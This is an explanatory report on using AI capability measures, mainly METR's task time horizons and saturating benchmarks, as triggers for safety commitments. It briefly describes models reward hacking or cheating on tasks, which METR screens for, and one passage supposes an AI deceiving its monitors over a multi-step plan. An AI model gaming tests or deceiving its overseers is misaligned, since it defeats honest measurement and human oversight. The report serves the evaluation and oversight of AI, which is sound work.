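# Open-Ended AI Capability Measures as Triggers for Changing Safety Strategy

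## Why tests with a maximum score make poor triggers

An AI capability trigger is a measured result at which a developer, government or other actor has promised in advance to change its safety strategy, for example by strengthening safeguards, delaying a release or halting training. Triggers exist because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. People find out what the finished model can do by testing it, so a promise to act "once AI is dangerous" means little until someone specifies the test and the result.

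Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does something like this for biology. It judges a new model against two thresholds for biological risk, CB-1 and CB-2, and sets the model's safeguards accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the outcome for two configurations of a single model. Fable, the one open to general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This is a loose sort of trigger, since it depends on Anthropic's judgement rather than on a specified score on a specified test.

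Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the share of correct answers. They are cheap to run and easy to compare, but their scores cannot go above 100%, which is a serious problem for a trigger.

### How a test fills up

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that AI companies used for years to promote their language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting it. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If a government had passed a law in 2023 that took effect when a model scored 90% on MMLU, GPT-4.1 would have triggered it. With a threshold of 95%, the law would never have taken effect, however capable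 the models became.

A test is saturated when models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says tests usually take one to three years to saturate.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was an attempt to win the room back. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. The organisers rejected any question that the leading models of the day could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts the contributors had about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers cut those down to the final set. Low scores were therefore partly a product of the design. The best result on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. (A figure of 13.4% for another OpenAI model, o3-mini, covers only the questions without images.)

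The best score on the exam by November 2026 was 74.2%, with tools, which Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That leaves some room for improvement, but how much is unclear because experts disagree about some of the answers. Testers have started to move away from the original exam anyway. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists it under "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

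The two scores aren't fully comparable, because o1 had no tools. According to a page on *Humanity's Last Exam* that reproduces part of Anthropic's April 2026 model card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. A trigger set at 60% would have fired only when the model had tools. Whoever writes a trigger therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

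*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper defines a test as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores bunch together at a lower level, the paper calls it stagnation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable.

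The count of 29 needs some care because the index measures only the gap between models' scores, so a hard test on which five models all score 30% counts as well. Akhtar and colleagues also calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few huge tests from dominating the results. For a 2,500-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, this gives an index of 0.84, which is "high", while the true number of questions gives practically zero. When they checked how much this choice matters, they found that the ordering of the benchmarks barely changes (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same one of five bands. The ordering is therefore more trustworthy than the total. Keeping the questions secret may not protect a trigger, since private tests were no less saturated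 than public ones, although only four of the 60 were private.

### What a point is worth near the top

The trouble starts well before a model reaches the maximum, and a little arithmetic shows why. Statisticians usually link ability to test score with a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Epoch AI uses this curve, with an extra term for how steep each test is, in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. If the difficulty is set to zero, solving the formula for ability gives the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. A score of 50% corresponds to an ability of 0, 73% to about 1, 88% to about 2 and 95% to about 3. Rising from 88% to 95% therefore takes about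 the same gain in ability as rising from 50% to 73%, although the first is a gain of 7 percentage points and the second 23.

Measurement error has to go through the same conversion. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is the typical amount by which the score would differ on another set of equally hard questions. The slope of the logistic curve at that point is p(1−p). Dividing the error by the slope gives the standard error in units of ability, 1/√(np(1−p)). For a test of 100 questions:

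| Score | Ability (log-odds) | Standard error, in points | Standard error, in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As scores approach 100%, the error in the score column shrinks while the error in the ability column grows. A score of 99% is precise to about one percentage point, but the ability estimate behind it is five times as uncertain as that of a model at 50%. Even the figure of 1.0 understates the uncertainty. A model whose true success rate is 99% will get all hundred questions right more than a third of the time, and then the formula gives no finite estimate of its ability.

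This error matters for a trigger because it makes the date of a crossing uncertain, and scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* can be used to estimate roughly by how much. They rose from 8.0% to 74.2% in 22 months, a gain of 3.5 units of log-odds, or perhaps 3.2 after an allowance, based on the Mythos Preview scores, for tools. That is one unit every six or seven months. At this pace, a standard error of 0.20 makes the date uncertain by about six weeks, one of 0.46 by three months, and one of 1.0 by more than half a year. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a trigger at 99% on a 100-question test could easily fire a year early or a year late.

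With 2,500 questions, the standard error at a score of 99% falls to 0.20, the same as with 100 questions at a score of 50%. But adding questions doesn't make up for a faulty answer key. On MMLU, a model that knew everything would score about 93%, and the formula would give it an ability of 2.6.

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. *Humanity's Last Exam* warns that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress. A fixed test can therefore tell models apart well only within a middle band of capability, called its dynamic range, and models pass through that band quickly.

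### A scale without a top and tasks that run out

An obvious response is to look for an open-ended measure, one with no maximum score. Several have come up as possible triggers. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model is likely to succeed. Elo-style ratings, also used in chess, rank models by their results in head-to-head comparisons. Two other measures are the ECI and pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text.

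But it is easy to make a scale without a maximum, such as the log-odds in the table above. Anybody could publish results from *Humanity's Last Exam* in log-odds tomorrow. The scale would run to infinity, but the exam would still have 2,500 questions and no way to separate two models that answer them all. People often confuse the length of a scale with the supply of hard tasks. METR's time horizon can in principle go up to months or years, but the tasks behind it will only reach that length if someone writes longer ones. By April 2026 Lee judged the collection "close to saturating". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR's own staff, added that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

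Saturation is easy to see in a benchmark with a maximum score because results cluster near that maximum. When an open-ended measure runs out of sufficiently difficult tasks, its score keeps rising and only the error bars show the problem. This makes the open-ended measure more misleading, at least for a reader who looks only at the headline figure.

Marking old questions more strictly can sometimes spread out the scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, which made them hard to tell apart. When a model had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score still has a maximum of 100%, so this method only delays the point at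 which the best models bunch near the top again.

### Levels, rates and kinds of scale

A level trigger fires when a measure passes a set value, and a rate trigger fires when it rises faster than a set speed. Some heat detectors, for example, go off at a fixed temperature, while others go off when the room warms unusually quickly. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are level triggers. The system card also includes an assessment of speed, which is that the acceleration of AI research is "in line with current trends".

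Rate triggers require much more of the scale. Temperature is the standard example. Someone who can only sort objects into cold, warm and hot has an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, so twice the reading means twice the temperature.

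A level trigger needs only an ordinal scale. A thermostat with unevenly spaced marks still works if the mark it switches at is in the right place. A rate trigger needs an interval scale, because a rate is a difference divided by a time and the differences have to be comparable. An interval scale is also enough for a trigger that fires when progress becomes twice as fast, because ratios of differences are meaningful even if the scale's zero is arbitrary. Only a trigger phrased as "twice as capable" would need a ratio scale.

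Percentage scores understate progress as they approach 100%. Suppose models improve by exactly one unit of log-odds every six months, starting from 50%. Their scores rise to 73%, 88% and then 95%, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. Steady progress looks like a slowdown, and a real acceleration could go unnoticed. Converting the scores to log-odds fixes this only if the logistic curve is the right one, and statisticians choose that curve largely by convention. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well but space the models differently, and the data alone may not be enough to determine which spacing is correct.

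### Three tests for a threshold

Three questions are therefore worth asking about any proposed threshold: can the measure still distinguish between levels of capability at that point, is it precise enough to show when the threshold was crossed, and does the threshold correspond to a danger?

A test with a maximum score can still distinguish between models near the threshold, as long as the threshold is in the middle of its range. If a danger begins at a score of 60%, the ceiling at 100% does no harm. But people choose thresholds in advance, usually for capabilities beyond those of current models, so they have to guess what score will correspond to the danger. The test's precision, measured in months of progress, depends on the number of questions and how fast models improve. An error equivalent to three months of progress is tolerable if the planned response takes a year to have an effect,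 but much less so if the response has to be in place before the next release.

Improving a test's scale would not show how its scores relate to danger. A high score on *Humanity's Last Exam* would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but the paper says it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The exam's rules also barred contributors from submitting anything related to weapons of mass destruction. A model could therefore pass any threshold on the exam without being asked about the danger that Anthropic's biological thresholds are meant to detect.

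## How METR computes a time horizon and what the trend shows

To place a model on a logistic curve, a tester has to know how difficult each question is. Item response theory, a statistical method long used for school exams, uses the answers to estimate the questions' difficulty and the test-takers' ability together, on a scale with no natural unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead timed skilled people on each task and used that time as the task's difficulty, which lets them express a model's ability in minutes or hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which they estimate the model has an even chance of success.

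### Timing people and running models

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Software scores every task automatically.

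METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, with bonuses on HCAST for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. The team used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' results better. They estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks that had no usable successful attempt. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time.

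Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two longer collections succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues left the failures out of the averages. If most people fail a hard task and only the fastest finish, its recorded length is too short. They suspect that this affects the longest tasks most, which would make models look weaker than they are. They also calculated a time horizon for the human experts by the same method and got about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early, so a two-hour horizon doesn't show that a model has overtaken the experts.

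The models get the same instructions as the people. A program called a scaffold lets the models run commands and see the results. METR ran each model about eight times on each task in the 2025 study and now runs it six times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without properly doing the task.

### The formula

For each model, METR fits this curve to the passes and failures:

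chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR chooses h and β for each model to make the observed results as likely as possible. This is the same logistic curve as in Epoch AI's index, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n.

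Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets equals 1/4. The 80% horizon is close to the 50% horizon when the slope is steep and far below it when the slope is shallow.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the AI can work unattended, as people often assume. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results. A model also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks, because METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

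The 50% could mean that a model solves every task of that length half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

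This affects how much retrying helps. If runs were independent, a 50% chance of success would rise to 98% over six attempts. With GPT-5's pattern, it would level off at around two-thirds. But GPT-5 already hardly ever fails on a third of the tasks, so a user who can pick out those tasks has a reliable tool for them.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at different levels of reliability

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting an error in the fitting procedure, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Those two figures are enough to recover the slope. Going from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds of success from 0 to 1.39. Going from 12 hours to 70 minutes means halving the task 3.4 times. So the model loses about 0.41 units of log-odds each time the task doubles in length, and the same slope gives a horizon for any other success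 rate:

| Success rate | Log-odds | Halvings from 12 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.3 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 7.1 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.1 | 19 seconds |

The same model therefore has a horizon of half a day or of 19 seconds, depending on the reliability someone asks for.

The bottom row isn't a measurement, though, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from a year earlier with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That's twice the figure for Opus 4.6, a far better model. This happens because Sonnet's curve falls more steeply, so the two curves cross at a task length of a bit under two minutes.

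Strong models have shallow slopes partly because they occasionally fail very easy tasks. Under a steep logistic curve, such failures would be almost impossible for a model with a long horizon, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. The two new horizons imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, more than ten times the figure in the table.

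This would be awkward for a level trigger. Opus 4.6 would have crossed a ten-hour threshold for the 50% horizon, but not if it had made no mistakes on short tasks. Giving all models the same slope removes part of the problem, because then their curves can't cross. That method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the others METR tried, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's usual method on nearly every measure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the estimates would be too sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

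The 80% horizon is easier to measure, but using it instead of the 50% horizon would trigger a safety commitment much later. Suppose a company promises to strengthen its security when a model can do 12-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 meets that condition at the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon would have to double another 3.4 times, which would take between 14 months and two years at the rates METR has measured.

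The right success rate depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a computer system can use a tool that fails half the time if it's easy to try again and obvious when an attempt has worked, so a 50% horizon, or one at an even lower success rate, is appropriate. But an AI trying to deceive the people monitoring it may get caught after one mistake. If a plan has 20 steps and each has to work the first time, a model that succeeds at 80% of the steps completes the plan about 1% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that succeeds at 99% of them. METR's tasks are poorly suited to measuring this second kind of danger, because very few of them penalize a single mistake.

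### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled every 213 days. The choice between the two reliability levels would therefore make little difference to a trigger based on the rate of growth.

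As a check, METR recalculated the trend using only models from 2023 onwards and leaving out tasks of under a minute. This gave a doubling time of 191 days, so extending the recent trend backwards would have matched the earlier progress fairly well. There were already signs of faster growth, because models from 2024 onwards alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them to be sure.

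Later data supported the faster rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks, with a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, so the horizon had doubled 7.7 times in the 35 months since GPT-4, or once every four and a half months.

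Only part of the drop from seven months per doubling to four reflects faster progress, because METR changed both the period it measured and the tasks it used. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered it to 131 days, mainly because they lowered the time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with either set of tasks, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. A government trigger set at a doubling time of 150 days for models since 2023 would have fired in January 2026 because METR had changed its tasks.

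The doubling time is still more dependable than any one horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope of the trend barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Why METR fits an exponential

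METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding and not a consequence of the formula. The trend appears as a straight line on METR's chart because the vertical axis is logarithmic.

Kwa and colleagues compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes every year, so it can't fit horizons that stay at seconds or minutes for years and then reach an hour. A hyperbolic curve grows in proportion to 1/(T − time), so it becomes infinite on a fixed date T. Both fitted poorly. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96) with only two parameters. With 11 leading models to fit, the team thought a more flexible curve would be more likely to follow the noise than to improve the forecast. They also rejected an S-curve, which eventually levels off. Its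 early part looks just like an exponential, so until growth slows there is almost no information about where the ceiling would be.

That is a reasonable case for using an exponential to summarise the past, but a weaker one for extending it into the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's newer data: an exponential, two that grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. They fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. One of the faster curves reached a one-month horizon ten months before the exponential did, and a 125-year horizon two and a half years before. The curve that levels off almost never reached a month. Thomas Kwa replied that most of the alternatives would probably fit badly if Moss included the models since 2019. Moss then included them and found that the overall conclusion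 hardly changed.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the exponential trend to fail eventually. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, with at least 50% success, would have what Kwa and colleagues describe as an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must go from a finite number of hours to infinity by that date, which is faster than any exponential. Triggers set at one month, one year and ten years might look well spaced on a logarithmic chart but all fire within a short time.

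### What the hours mean

Time horizons have a much wider range than most tests. The tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings, so GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 can appear on the same chart. METR had to write the shortest tasks specially because GPT-3 scored zero on everything in the other two collections.

The measure's most attractive feature is its unit, because "twelve hours of an expert's work" means something to a minister or a company board, unlike 0.41 units of log-odds. But the expert is someone new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. To test how much familiarity matters, METR gave contractors a few real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour task for a contractor would take an experienced member of staff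 between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The experiment was tiny, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a reader who imagines a senior engineer's long day is probably overestimating the amount of work involved.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the model can waste. These tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, while the team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. The time horizons also apply to software and research tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen.

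For a rate trigger, each doubling of the time horizon should also represent the same gain in ability. METR assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship from the data instead. The assumption held fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

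The damage to the trend is smaller than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, their results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996). METR's chart seems to track ability well, with some of the minutes mislabelled. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the relationship between ability and minutes stays regular for tasks longer than a day, where people would now want to put a threshold.

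### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

If the trend is reliable, an actor can estimate when a trigger will fire and prepare for it. Errors in the measured horizon have little effect on this estimate. If every true horizon is half the measured value, models reach a threshold one doubling time late, which is four to seven months. An error in the growth rate matters far more. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model would reach one working month (167 hours) in 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 9.6 years.

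On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon a model would reach by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought progress might have accelerated, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

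On 20 February, METR added Opus 4.6 to its results, with a horizon of about 12 hours. That was more than double the horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. A doubling time of four months would have given an increase of about 50% over that period. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

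Cotra used the trend sensibly, but there were two trends to choose from. From Opus 4.5's time horizon, doubling every seven months gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives about 45. Her median was close to 20 hours, and 45 was above the range to which she gave a 60% chance. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published new estimates that favoured the faster trend.

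It's less clear that one new result justified such a large revision. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump from Opus 4.5 could have been mostly noise. Cotra acknowledged this and said she didn't take the number literally. She relied more on the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also followed precise instructions to build software that would take a person weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler.

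Cotra also doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful much beyond this point. A month-long project can be split among several people fairly easily, whereas an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide. She suspects that most very long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, by having some copies plan the work and others carry it out. She doesn't expect this to work fully, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months. To the extent that it does work, horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

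METR's original tasks can't show whether 24 hours or 100 hours was the better forecast. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and only the lowest figure in Cotra's range, 15 hours, is below that limit.

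## Where time horizons become unreliable

METR's 16-hour limit reflects a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original results took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once models could do most of these, each new result depended on a few longer tasks.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to deal with confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks on which a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

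The longer tasks reduced the uncertainty at first. On the old suite, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and on the new suite it was 2.3 times. But METR warned in the same announcement that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

Three weeks later, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme estimates. The estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was still 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, so the benefit of the extra tasks had lasted for only one model release.

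The intervals for earlier models on the new suite were much narrower. In this table, all but the last row date from January, before the correction:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
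| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 the horizon grew about 90-fold and the relative uncertainty stayed roughly the same. It then tripled with one model.

In May, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It added its warning about higher readings the same day. A lower bound of 16 hours shows that a model has passed a ten-hour threshold, but not whether it has passed a 24-hour one.

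In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as ending with Mythos Preview. METR's next results came out on 20 November, more than six months after the Mythos Preview result. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they tripled during that gap, but a trigger tied to the public chart couldn't have fired. METR also doesn't promise to test every model. By August it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

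### Why solving nearly everything widens the interval

METR calculates its 95% intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of these estimates, so it is wide when the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are drawn.

Suppose a suite has ten very long tasks and a model fails five of them. If we draw ten times at random from these tasks, with replacement, the chance of drawing no failures is 0.5 to the power of 10, or 0.1%. If the model fails only one of the ten, the chance is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. The model therefore passes every very long task in more than a third of the resampled suites. The curve fitted to such a suite must still fall eventually, so it slopes gently and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task.

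This also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. The estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end, because the model's many successes on medium-length tasks are evidence against a much shorter horizon. There is very little evidence against a much longer one. Cotra discussed 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. The upper end of the interval is 66 hours, more than double the length of the longest task in METR's suite, which takes about 30 hours.

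Running the model more often on the same tasks barely improves the estimate, because repeated runs of a task usually have the same result. Adding short tasks doesn't help much either, because a strong model can predictably do them. METR needs more long tasks, which are expensive. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. Having four people attempt each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take up to 4,800 hours of skilled work, nearly twice what METR collected for its original suite. Many of the attempts would probably fail and give no usable time.

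### How the choice of tasks moves the result

METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long the longest tasks take. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times, down from 6 of 14 in the old suite. Human times are missing or unusable for 29% of tasks across the whole suite, but for 84% of these long tasks. Any threshold for current models would have to be set in this long range.

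ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that the doubling time is robust but the horizons are less so. Allowing for random error in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error matters much more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, before counting other errors. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR doesn't do, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

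ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The newest models' measured horizons would then also be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The new suite also shortened the measured doubling time, mostly by changing the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, so the doubling time between the two models fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

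METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite better and the change worth making. It also says its confidence intervals understate how surprising the change in doubling time is. The new doubling time is inside the old interval, but that interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170.

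Anyone using the measure as a trigger would therefore want to specify a version of the suite. But a fixed suite saturates, as this one did within weeks, and the trigger then has to move to a new suite that gives somewhat different numbers.

The suite also has fewer independent tasks than its total of 228 suggests, because the tasks belong to 79 families and a model that solves one task in a family tends to solve the others. METR's weighting partly corrects for this by counting a family of nine tasks as much as three unrelated tasks. But a model can still score higher because it happens to be good at one large family, and training on similar tasks could have the same effect.

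The software that runs the tests has a smaller effect. In January METR also moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR compared the scores of five models and found a statistically significant difference for two, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better on Vivaria. All of these changes are within the existing intervals, but changes of this size could move a model across a two-hour threshold.

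### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The suite isn't the only source of error, because METR's assumption that every doubling in length adds the same difficulty fails between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, discovered this by taking METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models and replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a curve:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log of human time)

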